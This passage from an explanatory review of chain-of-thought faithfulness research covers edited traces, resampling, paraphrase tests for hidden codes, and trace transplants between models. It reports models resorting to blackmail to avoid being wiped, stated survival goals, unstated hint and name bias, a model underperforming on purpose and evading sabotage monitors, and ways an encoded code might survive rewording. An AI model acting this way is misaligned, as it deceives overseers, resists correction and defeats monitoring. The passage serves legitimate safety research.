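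Success rates were close to perfect in most cases. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the worst at recovering. The two strongest models still succeeded more than 99% of the time after up to five wrong steps separated by some reasoning. By Lanham and colleagues' measure, results like these would give an area near zero and suggest that the trace hardly mattered. Von Recum and colleagues instead count them as evidence of robust reasoning.

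The text after the edits suggests that the models repaired the damage rather than ignored it. About 15% of sentences in the unedited traces expressed doubt, and this share rose sharply after an edit, then returned to normal within about five sentences. After the invented fact, for instance, one model wrote that it was "not quite right" and went back to the problem statement. A wrong step also made the traces longer, which would be hard to explain if the models had ignored it. Traces from eight models grew by 9 to 32%, and those from the ninth became nearly five times as long.

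Von Recum and colleagues also call doubt a central mechanism of recovery, but the evidence for this is weaker. Doubt was only slightly more common in the traces that ended in a correct answer. Adding the word "Wait" after a wrong step or an invented fact raised the success rate by at most about one percentage point, although there was little room for improvement. The experiment also used only problems that all the models had already solved, so a model could often have responded to something odd in the trace by starting again from the question.

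A model can also correct an error without the correction appearing in its trace. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, had GPT-5 write one arithmetic error for each question, placed it at the start of the model's reasoning, and scored the trace's conclusion separately from the final answer. In one case, the trace contained the error 3 + 4 = 6 and ended with an answer of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18.

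On grade-school maths problems, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family reached a wrong conclusion in the trace and then gave the correct final answer without acknowledging the error in 55 to 78% of cases. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. On harder problems, they recovered silently in 41 to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected itself openly more often, in 43% of the easier cases and 82% of the harder ones, and recovered silently in 20% and 11%. A person who followed a trace with a silent recovery would get the wrong answer, so the trace fails as a replay even though the model succeeded.

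Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the error internally. They argue against memorised answers by showing that the effect persists on newly written problems. To test whether the models ignore the trace and solve the problem again when they write the final answer, they hid the question and left only the corrupted trace. The silent recoveries continued. But a trace containing "3 + 4 = 6" still contains the 3 and the 4, so a model can redo the sum. The control shows that a model can recover from the trace alone, but not that it does so when the question is also visible.

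Silent repair is rare in unedited traces. In Phan and colleagues' unedited runs on the grade-school problems, the models reached a wrong conclusion in 4 to 18% of traces, and only 5 to 11% of those led to a correct final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports finding no silently corrected errors in ordinary traces, except in cases where the model had probably seen the question in training. Selection can explain much of the difference between edited and unedited traces, because a model's own errors tend to occur on problems it finds hard, whereas experimenters insert errors into many problems the model could easily solve.

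A model might also behave differently because it notices that its trace has been altered. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four large open models: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. The researchers altered half of the traces and warned the models that this might have happened. The models were only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing at telling which traces had been altered, and often not significantly so, even when the entire second half of a trace was missing. Without the warning, they did no better than chance. They spotted changes in other models' traces about as well as in their own.

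When Napa and colleagues told the models that a trace contained one irrelevant extra step, the models located it in 42.5 to 89.5% of cases. They almost never located a deleted or reworded step. This is compatible with the high recovery rates, because a model can notice that "3 + 4 = 6" is false and treat it as its own mistake. The results also suggest that deliberate reactions to tampering aren't a major problem for these experiments yet, at least with open models. Closed frontier models may be better at detecting edits, but outsiders can't run this test on them.

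### Preventing repair

An experimenter can stop a model from repairing an error in the trace by forcing an answer straight after it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step, deleted all the later ones and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They did this for three small instruction-tuned models on three tasks, with 100 problems per task:

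- GSM8K (grade-school maths), where "15 × 2 = 30" might become "15 × 2 = 32"
- Dyck-n (matching brackets), where they misstated how many brackets were still open
- PrOntoQA (logic puzzles about invented categories), where "Every wumpus is a zumpus" might become "No wumpus is a zumpus".

Their measure starts from the margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for the best wrong one:

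drop = 100 × (margin with the clean trace − margin with the corrupted trace) / |margin with the clean trace|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the drop is 75%. A drop above 100% means that a wrong answer now scores higher than the correct one, and a negative drop means that the corruption increased the correct answer's margin. Ye and colleagues also divide every margin by a constant for each model to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out when the drop is calculated.

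When Ye and colleagues corrupted and shortened the models' traces on the maths problems, preference for the correct answer fell by an average of 97% for Llama, 96% for DeepSeek-Coder and 61% for Gemma. On the logic puzzles, it fell by an average of 21% for Llama and 84% for DeepSeek-Coder, but rose by 52% for Gemma, which got 99% of these puzzles right. The drops on the bracket task were small, but the models also did poorly there, and Gemma got every problem wrong.

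Ye and colleagues then looked for the step where corruption did the most damage, leaving out the first step. They report that this peak comes 70 to 85% of the way through a trace, and that later steps contribute little or even do harm. Their table of results gives these positions:

| Task | Steps | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
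| Dyck-n | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine peaks fall within the stated range. On the logic puzzles, the peaks for Llama and DeepSeek-Coder came at the last step, which leaves no later steps for influence to decay over. The table supports the weaker claim that corruption did the most damage somewhere in the last 40% of the trace.

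The position of the peak is also hard to interpret, because each test corrupts one step and removes all the later ones. When step 3 of 8 is corrupted, the loss of steps 4 to 8 could account for the drop. Ye and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a small drop might only mean that the earlier steps were already enough. Comparing each corrupted prefix with a correct prefix of the same length would isolate the effect of the error.

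*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) also relies on forced answers. Its method adds small random amounts to the numbers in a step and in the steps before it, then measures how the model's immediate answer changes. Steps with a real effect count as "true thinking" and steps with almost none as "decorative". "Decorative" is too strong a label for some steps. If a model checks a calculation and finds it correct, the check shouldn't change the answer, but it would have mattered if the calculation had been wrong.

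### Resampling from a chosen sentence

An experimenter can also delete a sentence and let the model write something else in its place. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) built a set of methods on this idea in *Thought Branches*. They argue that a single trace is a poor guide to how a model reasons, since the model could have written many others from the same prompt. So they keep the trace up to a chosen sentence, have the model continue from there 100 times, and look at the distribution of outcomes.

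A sentence is important if this distribution changes when the model writes something with a different meaning in its place:

importance = D(outcomes with the sentence replaced ‖ outcomes with the sentence kept)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x. Suppose a model chooses an action 60% of the time after a sentence and 40% of the time after a replacement. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.08. If the sentence makes no difference, its importance is 0.

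Importance on its own runs into the problem of self-repair. If an experimenter deletes "The remainders of the powers of 7 repeat as 2, 4, 3, 1", the model may write the same thing two sentences later and answer 1 as before. The sentence then looks unimportant although the model needed the idea. Macar and colleagues therefore also measure resilience, which is how many rounds of resampling an idea survives:

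1. Have the model continue from the point where the sentence stood.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is close enough, resample again from that point and add one to the score.
4. Stop when no sentence in the new text is close enough.

They then recalculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never came back.

Macar and colleagues' main case is a scenario that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025. A model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. For each of four reasoning models, Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that led to blackmail and resampled from every sentence.

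Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their recalculated importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. In a choice between two roughly equal options, an importance of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. All the types of sentence had looked about equally important before the recalculation allowed for ideas that come back after being removed.

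The result for plans follows partly from the method, because a trace in which no sentence resembles "threaten to expose the affair" is unlikely to end with that threat. The result for survival statements is more informative, because the model could easily have blackmailed the executive to survive or for another reason. It shows that *writing* about survival had little effect on the decision. But the prompt still mentioned the coming wipe, and Macar and colleagues caution that their method can't rule out a motive the model never writes down.

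*Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, reports a similar pattern in problem-solving traces. When the model could continue freely, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty influenced the outcome more than sentences that did a calculation or recalled a fact. One likely reason is that a model can easily redo a missing calculation, whereas a different plan changes the steps that follow. Inserting a wrong number may therefore test the part of a trace that the model can most easily replace.

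### On-policy and off-policy edits

Macar and colleagues also tested whether the source of the inserted text matters. They added sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns, alternatives and similar thoughts to traces from the blackmail scenario and a related whistleblowing scenario. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's trace, or taken from a different trace by the same model. For the on-policy version, they sampled candidate sentences from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

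The difference in final outcomes was large. Off-policy sentences mostly had close to no effect on how often the model chose blackmail or whistleblowing. Some on-policy sentences eliminated these choices completely. But the difference was much smaller in the text immediately around the insertion:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift |
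|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled (on-policy) | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. On-policy sentences shifted the plan only 3 to 5 percentage points more often in the blackmail scenario and 9 to 17 points more often in the whistleblowing scenario.

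These results are compatible because the table covers only 128 characters on either side of the insertion. A model can change direction within that span and return to its old plan a few sentences later. It can also switch to an equally bad plan. In one example, after the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?", a model stopped thinking about the executive's passcode and turned to exploiting his affair. Measuring the immediate reaction is therefore a poor substitute for following the trace to its end.

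Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate how much a trace matters, because the inserted text is unlike what the model would write and prompts it to correct course. Resampled sentences may also fit the current plan better. An objection the model generates, such as "However, that's speculative", responds to the idea just before it, while a stock expression of doubt could go anywhere. Edits that the model itself rated as likely still had less effect than resampled sentences, so how likely the model finds the text isn't the whole explanation.

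The pattern changed on maths problems, where the resampled sentences had no local effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones, and shifted the plan less often (55.1% against 64.7%). This difference matters because researchers mostly run the added-mistake test on problems with a definite answer. An unchanged answer after an off-policy mistake may well understate the model's dependence on its trace, but the blackmail results don't show by how much, or even that the bias is always in that direction. On-policy mistakes would be better evidence, but they are hard to collect on problems that a model nearly always gets right.

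### Moving a trace written under a hint

The same resampling method can show how something influences a trace that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They compared 100 answers with the hint to 100 without, and found 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

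They then added each trace to a prompt without the hint, one sentence at a time, and had the model continue 100 times after each added sentence. The hinted answer became more likely as more of the trace was included, usually gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The model didn't immediately treat the reasoning as flawed and backtrack.

A trace can therefore reproduce an answer while leaving out its cause. For example, a question might have two good arguments for A and two for B. A model that has seen a hint for B might recall both arguments for B, only one for A, and stop before checking its conclusion. Every sentence it writes could be true. A reader who sees only those sentences will also lean towards B, without knowing about the hint. The hint affected which facts the model selected and which checks it skipped. In Macar and colleagues' traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less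 often when the model had seen a hint.

They call this "nudged reasoning" and contrast it with the idea that the model picks the hinted answer first and then invents a justification. The gradual rise fits their view, but they chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, and almost any trace that ends in an answer should make that answer more likely as a reader sees more of it. They did not compare these traces with ones that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If those produced the same curve, the gradual rise would be a feature of traces in general rather than of how hints work.

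Macar and colleagues found a related effect in hiring decisions by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They kept each CV the same but changed the candidate's name to suggest a different gender and ethnicity, an influence the model almost never mentions in its traces. Across eight CVs, the kinds of sentences in the trace statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in interview decisions between names suggesting a Black woman and names suggesting a White man, and the relationship was significant for five of the eight. A regression like this is weaker evidence of cause than a transplant, but it suggests that the bias works mostly through what the model writes about each candidate.

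## Rewording the reasoning

Rewording a trace is supposed to change only how it is written, whereas cutting it or inserting an error also changes what it means. If a reader does as well with a reworded trace as with the original, the author's success probably didn't depend on the exact words. If the reader does worse even though the meaning is the same, something other than the readable meaning was helping.

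The reasoning's wording might contain a code. Suppose that, on the 7^100 question, a model tends to write "so" when it is likely to answer 1 and "thus" when it is likely to answer 4, and that this word then affects its answer. Either sentence would look ordinary to a person. Researchers call this encoded reasoning, or steganography, and a paraphrase that used "so" throughout would erase it. Lanham and colleagues suggested that training on human preferences might produce such a code in two ways. Rewarding correct answers while favouring short responses might encourage the model to pack more information into each word. Penalising some kinds of reasoning might encourage the model to disguise them.

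### Rewording the start of a trace

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether the wording of the reasoning contained a hidden code, using the same prefixes as in their early answering test. A language model reworded each prefix without seeing the question, to keep it from steering the text toward the right answer. The original model then continued the reasoning from the reworded prefix and answered. For almost all tasks and prefix lengths, its accuracy closely matched its accuracy with the original wording.

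They didn't reword whole traces because the paraphrase would nearly always have included the final answer, and the model could simply have copied it.

The free continuation avoids this problem, but the model writes everything after the reworded prefix in its own words, so it can start using a code again. It can also solve the task afresh if the rewording removed something important. Either would keep accuracy up even if the original wording had mattered. The test is most informative for long prefixes, which leave the model little to write, but those prefixes are also the most likely to contain the answer.

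Also, the full trace had raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points only on the algebra problems, so on the other tasks even a paraphrase that removed the whole gain would have been hard to detect. Counting how often rewording changed the *answer* would have been a more sensitive test, especially on the logic questions, where the trace often changed the answer without much effect on accuracy.

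Paraphrases can also change the meaning by accident. In the published example, the original trace concludes that the only similarity between light and sound is that both are waves, and picks option C. The paraphrased trace keeps the similarity but drops the word "only" and doesn't name an option. If accuracy had fallen, it would have been hard to tell whether the paraphrase had removed a code or ordinary information.

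The 2023 result is therefore decent evidence that wording doesn't have a large effect on algebra problems, and weak evidence about the other tasks. The model also predates the practice of rewarding long traces only for ending in a correct answer, and that practice is the main reason to worry about codes today.

### Training on reworded traces

In 2025, Fabien Roger tested a model trained to write long traces, and described the results in Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* The experiment had four steps:

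1. Collect 10,000 traces with correct answers to maths problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reword each trace.
3. Take the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not yet learned to write such traces, and train one copy on the original traces and another on the reworded ones.
4. Give both copies problems from MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and compare how often a single attempt is correct.

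The two copies were almost equally accurate. Roger concluded that encoded reasoning does not play a significant role in how the model solves these problems.

This test is stricter than a single replay. In Lanham and colleagues' experiment, the model that read the reasoning was the same one that might have learned a code, and it could return to that code as soon as it began to write. Here, one copy learned to reason only from reworded text. At test time it was given no trace from which to copy an answer, so it had to solve the problems by writing its own reasoning from the first word.

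Roger also trained models on other versions of the traces. The weaker base models, labelled XL, L, M and S, come from the same company.

| Training text | Base models | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Traces reworded as a whole | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and weaker models | Little difference from the original traces |
| Traces reworded in separate chunks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and weaker models | Somewhat lower, especially for small models |
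| Traces with 5% of words missing | L | Slightly lower |
| Traces with 20% of words missing | L | Much lower |
| Counting from 1 to 3,000 | L | Poor |

Training a model to answer with an empty trace also gave poor results, so the gain came from the reasoning text and not just from extra computation. Roger treats the result of removing words as ambiguous, because removal would disrupt a fragile code but also makes the text harder to learn from. The results did not differ significantly between removing words from original traces and removing them from reworded ones.

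The published examples show that the rewording changed the meaning as well as the style. In one of them, the model correctly works out that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and then writes, "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The reworded trace replaces "Actually, hang on" with "This is wrong". The copy trained on such traces learned to do the same: on this problem, it found the correct sine and cosine, declared them wrong and tried something else. Accuracy held up even though some of the text was now false. That strengthens the case that the exact wording didn't matter much, but it also means that some of the readable meaning didn't either.

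A more direct test would reword the trace while the model is still writing it. A second model would paraphrase each paragraph as it appeared, and the first would continue from the paraphrase. Roger tried an exploratory version, which seemed to distract the model. Asking the model to split its reasoning into blocks, even without rewording them, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%. A drop in accuracy would therefore be weak evidence of a code in the trace unless the model had first learned to work in blocks.

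### How a code could survive

In comments on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, readers of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* pointed out that a paraphrase might translate a code instead of removing it. Suppose a model uses a numbered list when an equation should come next and a bulleted list otherwise. A paraphraser that consistently swaps the two kinds of list preserves the information, and a model trained on the paraphrases can learn the new code. Using only bulleted lists, or choosing between the two kinds at random, would remove the information.

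Roger had told the paraphraser to follow standard formatting rules and had sampled its output with some randomness, so he expected at least a fifth of any such code to be lost. He used this to set a rough limit:

accuracy due to the code ≤ accuracy lost through rewording / share of the code that rewording breaks

He put the limit at about 7 percentage points, which implies that rewording lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points (1.4 / 0.2 = 7). Reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so a code could account for at most about 14% of the benefit. A loss of 5 points would have concerned him much more. By the same calculation, a code could then have contributed up to 25 points, or about half of the benefit.

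The limit is quite sensitive to the guess that rewording breaks a fifth of the code. If it broke only a twentieth, the limit would be 28 points. Chance also affects the limit. Roger measured accuracy on 1,500 attempts, and the difference between two such measurements has a standard error of one to two points. The true loss could easily have been 3 points, which would raise the limit to 15. The formula also assumes that breaking a fifth of a code removes at least a fifth of its benefit. A code that repeated everything several times might lose a fifth of its signals and keep all of its benefit.

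Even so, encoded reasoning would have to be both important and unusually robust to explain these results. The best evidence for it is that the chunked paraphrases lowered accuracy, since they were less consistent in style and so less likely to preserve a code. But inconsistent text is also harder to imitate, and Roger didn't filter out chunked paraphrases whose length had changed by more than a quarter, although he did so for the main set.

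Even if the original model used a code, the two copies could perform equally well because neither learned it. Ten thousand examples may be enough to teach a model to reason in ordinary steps but too few to teach it a subtle code. If both copies are much less accurate than the original model, comparing them can't rule out a code that only the original had learned.

Rewording also can't remove information carried by the choice of which facts to mention. A model might mention one true fact when it leans towards A and another when it leans towards B. A good paraphrase keeps whichever fact the model mentioned, and so keeps the signal. Roger calls this semantic encoded reasoning, and guesses that current models use as little of it as they do of the other kind. A paraphrase would also have preserved the one-sided choice of facts in Macar and colleagues' hinted traces, even though that choice didn't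 depend on a code.

Another reader objected that maths problems may also be a poor test, because a model with plenty of room to write has little need to compress or hide anything. Roger had used traces written with a fairly generous length limit and agreed that repeating the experiment with a tighter one would be interesting.

### Information that only a related model picks up

A Claude model that rewords another Claude model's traces might recognise and preserve any code in them, because the two models are related. Roger would be very surprised if Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do this, but research on *subliminal learning* shows that text can carry information which depends on the model that wrote it.

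*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers. When asked its favourite animal, the student sometimes named cats, with replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", although the training text never mentioned them. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and a small Qwen model, and other researchers later found it in a small Gemma model.

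Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed only between models with a shared base. The information in the numbers must therefore depend on the particular model, since any capable model should have been able to learn from a message about cats spelled out in them. A likely explanation is that the teacher and student start from almost the same parameters, so training the student to choose numbers as the teacher does moves its parameters toward the teacher's and gives it the liking for cats too.

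The 2026 paper disputes how general the effect is and attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

Subliminal learning also differs from replay because the student changes through training on many examples, whereas a reader in a replay has fixed parameters and sees one trace. The effect therefore doesn't show that a model can decode a hidden argument in a text it is reading. But it complicates experiments that train a model on a related model's traces, because the student might gain something from them that an unrelated model could not. In Roger's experiment, the copy trained on the original traces shared a base model with the model that wrote them, so it could have benefited in this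 way. Since the copy trained on reworded traces did almost as well, any such benefit was probably small, unless the paraphrases preserved it.

### Traces that are hard to read

A code is hard to spot because the text looks normal. Some traces instead switch languages, use dense shorthand or contain fragments that make no sense to a person. There are two ways to explain this.

The odd text may help the model answer correctly. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward plain English for its own sake, so a shorthand that helps the model should become more common. A specialist's notes can likewise be unreadable to outsiders because they only need to help the specialist.

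A phrase in the trace may also be a by-product of training. Rewarding a correct answer reinforces the whole trace, so a phrase that happened to appear in many successful traces could persist even if it never helped the model reach the answer.

Deleting the illegible parts is an obvious way to decide between these explanations. An experimenter scores each passage for legibility, removes the illegible ones, and has the model that wrote the trace answer from what is left. If accuracy stays the same, the deleted text was probably a by-product. If accuracy falls, the text may have been useful, but the deletion could also have left gaps that confused the model. The control is to delete the same amount of legible text instead. Suppose that accuracy is 80% with the full trace, 50% without the illegible parts and 55% without an equal amount of legible text. These invented figures would mean that the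 illegible parts were about as useful as the rest, not that they contained a special kind of reasoning.

If the illegible parts are useful, the next step is to translate them into plain language. When a translation works as well as the original, the odd text was shorthand for a strategy that can be stated in ordinary words. A failed translation is harder to interpret, because the translator may have mistranslated the text. A translator that is too capable may replace a passage it can't translate with its own solution, so the translation can succeed without preserving the original strategy.

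Both explanations can be true of different passages in the same trace. Training data also strongly affects readability, so it is risky to treat strange text as a sign of strange reasoning. A commenter in the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* suggests that Claude's traces read naturally partly because Anthropic used to train directly on the traces of its earlier models, and later used text from those models to train newer ones. They also recall that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces were much more readable than those of OpenAI's o1. This is an outsider's guess, but if it is right, Roger looked for hidden reasoning in a model whose training had already favoured ordinary prose, and his result would be a poor guide to models trained without that influence.

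### Developers' statements about 2026 models

Recent statements from developers suggest that traces are still mostly readable but are becoming less useful for oversight. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's reasoning as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Readers can look up jargon, so this is closer to shorthand than to a code. But it makes paraphrase tests harder to run, because the paraphraser has to understand the jargon to preserve its meaning.

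OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that the model's monitorability is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can detect misbehaviour. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks.

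OpenAI has not seen evidence of Astra concealing reasoning within ordinary text. It infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model that can't hide its reasoning in the trace has to manage without writing it down. A commentator in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* thinks OpenAI is unjustified in claiming that the model can't hide its reasoning this way. Finding no evidence of concealment is weaker than showing that the model can't do it, and how much weaker depends on how hard OpenAI looked.

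Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that the company's ability to rely on reading traces is "progressively diminishing". Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, although it tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, so that training doesn't teach models to hide things there.
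- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models are becoming much more capable without writing any reasoning at all.

Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable. But the last one weakens OpenAI's reassurance about Astra, because models can do more tasks with little written reasoning as they improve. It also limits what rewording can test, since a paraphrase can remove information hidden in the text but can't reveal reasoning that the model never wrote down.

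Changes in model design could increase the amount of unwritten reasoning. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can perform more sequential steps before it has to write anything. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. This worried them more than the effect on monitoring Astra's own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, because others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

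## Giving one model's full reasoning to another model

A model that rereads its own trace still has the knowledge and habits that produced it. Another model may lack them, so giving it the whole trace is a more direct test of sufficiency. The transplant has four steps:

1. Give the author a problem and save the trace it writes.
2. Delete the sentences that state the final answer.
3. Put the remaining text in the reader's context, together with the same problem.
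4. Collect the reader's answer and compare it with the author's answer, the correct answer and the reader's answer without the trace.

Many reasoning models write their reasoning between a pair of markers. An experimenter can put one model's reasoning between a second model's markers, and the second model then answers as if it had just finished reasoning. The experimenter can also paste the reasoning into the second model's prompt, but then the result may depend on the prompt's instructions for using it.

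Deleting the answer is harder than it looks. Suppose that a patient's QT interval, a measurement from a heart tracing, is 400 milliseconds at 75 beats per minute. The question asks for the interval corrected for heart rate, and the author writes:

"Bazett's formula divides the QT interval by the square root of the time between beats. At 75 beats per minute, that time is 60/75 = 0.8 seconds. The square root of 0.8 is 0.894, so the corrected interval is 400/0.894 = 447 milliseconds."

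Deleting only the last sentence leaves 447 in the sentence before it, while deleting both sentences removes part of the reasoning along with the leaked number.

### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy misses successful replays of wrong answers, while consistency can be high simply because every reader already knew the answer.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, therefore measured both. In simplified form, their second measure is:

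consistency = pairs of models that give matching answers / all pairs of models

Suppose the QT trace mistakenly uses a cube root, which gives 431. If four of five models answer 431 and one gives the correct answer, 447, six of the ten pairs of models match. Consistency is then 60%, while accuracy is 20%.

### Five models on medical calculations

Pal and colleagues exchanged reasoning traces between five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. In MedCalc-Bench, a model must work out a clinical value from a patient note, much as in the QT example. In Instruction Induction, it must infer the instruction that connects five pairs of inputs and outputs. The researchers had another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, delete sentences in the traces that stated an answer, and instructed it to leave the rest unchanged.

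On the medical questions, sharing a trace raised consistency from a baseline of 25% to 66%. Pal and colleagues also had each model write two traces for the same question, one by always choosing the most likely token and one by sampling. The model's two answers matched in only 20 to 50% of cases. Different models reading the same trace could therefore agree more often than a single model agreed with itself across two traces, which is good evidence that the trace strongly influenced the answer.

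Much of the agreement was on wrong answers. The readers' average accuracy was at most 41% for any shared trace, so pairs of models can't have agreed on the correct answer more than 41% of the time, and at least 25 of the 66 percentage points of agreement must come from matching wrong answers. Some answers marked wrong may have been right, because the benchmark's creators later corrected some of its reference answers. The consistency results held up on the corrected version, but consistency doesn't use reference answers, so we can't tell from this how much of the agreement was on errors.

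The gain on Instruction Induction was smaller, from 54% to 62%. Accuracy on this task measured how similar in meaning an answer was to a reference instruction. It averaged 0.55 without reasoning and at most 0.61 with a shared trace, so it is hard to tell a useful trace from a useless one by this score.

Accuracy on the medical questions is more informative. In the table below, each row gives the source of the trace and each column gives the model that read it. Where the two names match, the model read its own trace. The stated answers were removed from all traces.

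| Source of the trace | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | gpt-oss 20B | QwQ 32B | DAPO 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 10% | 18% | 45% | 36% | 38% |
| Nemotron | 14% | 15% | 24% | 30% | 34% |
| OpenThinker | 21% | 24% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| gpt-oss | 26% | 44% | 43% | 40% | 44% |
| QwQ | 34% | 37% | 39% | 38% | 37% |
| DAPO | 31% | 40% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

When the smallest model, Nemotron, read QwQ's traces, it recovered most of QwQ's advantage. The recovered share is (34 − 10) / (38 − 10), or about 86%, with no reasoning as the baseline, and (34 − 14) / (38 − 14), or about 83%, with Nemotron's own reasoning as the baseline. The two shares are close because Nemotron's own reasoning hardly helped it. Both are rough because there were only 100 questions. If Nemotron had answered five more correctly, the first share would have been 104%.

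The formula also gives 86% when gpt-oss reads QwQ's traces, since (39 − 45) / (38 − 45) is 0.86, but these traces lowered gpt-oss's accuracy by six points, from 45% to 39%. The recovered share measures how far the reader's accuracy moved towards the author's, so a high share can reflect a drop in accuracy when the reader starts above the author.

OpenThinker's traces had the clearest effect of this kind. Without a trace, the five models scored between 10% and 45%. With OpenThinker's traces, they scored between 21% and 26%. The weakest model improved and the three strongest got worse, so the traces mattered more than the ability of the model reading them.

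### Traces from several models, and trained authors

Pal and colleagues also built traces sentence by sentence using more than one model. At each step, the generating models each proposed three continuations of up to 15 tokens. A separate evaluator model chose the continuation to which it gave the highest average probability per token. That continuation joined the trace, and the process repeated until a generator ended its reasoning or the trace reached a length limit.

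These mixed traces generally produced the most agreement, and in a small study people also tended to prefer the more consistent traces. The gain in accuracy was small. On the medical questions, readers averaged 40% with the best combination, compared with 39% with gpt-oss's traces alone. In that combination, QwQ and DAPO proposed sentences and gpt-oss chose between them. Nemotron scored 39% with this arrangement, but only 28% when gpt-oss and DAPO swapped roles.

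A mixed trace is written by more than one model, so it can't be a faithful record of how one model solved the problem, even if it is replayable. The lack of faithfulness doesn't matter if the goal is only to find a text that helps other models, but it shows that a search for transferable traces can produce unfaithful ones.

Training the author can make its traces more influential without making them more useful. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on medical calculations with reinforcement learning, then gave their traces to the same five readers:

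| Author | Author's accuracy | Readers' accuracy | Readers' consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11% → 18% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12% → 45% | 25% → 44% | 25% → 46% |

After training, consistency rose with both models' traces, but the readers' accuracy rose only with Llama's. The flat accuracy with the DeepSeek model's traces makes sense because that model was still weak. Before training, its readers scored about the same as they did with no trace and seldom agreed, so they probably took little from the text. After training, they agreed far more often, but the model was still right only 18% of the time. Following its traces more closely could easily have made the readers less accurate.

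### Errors corrected and correct answers lost

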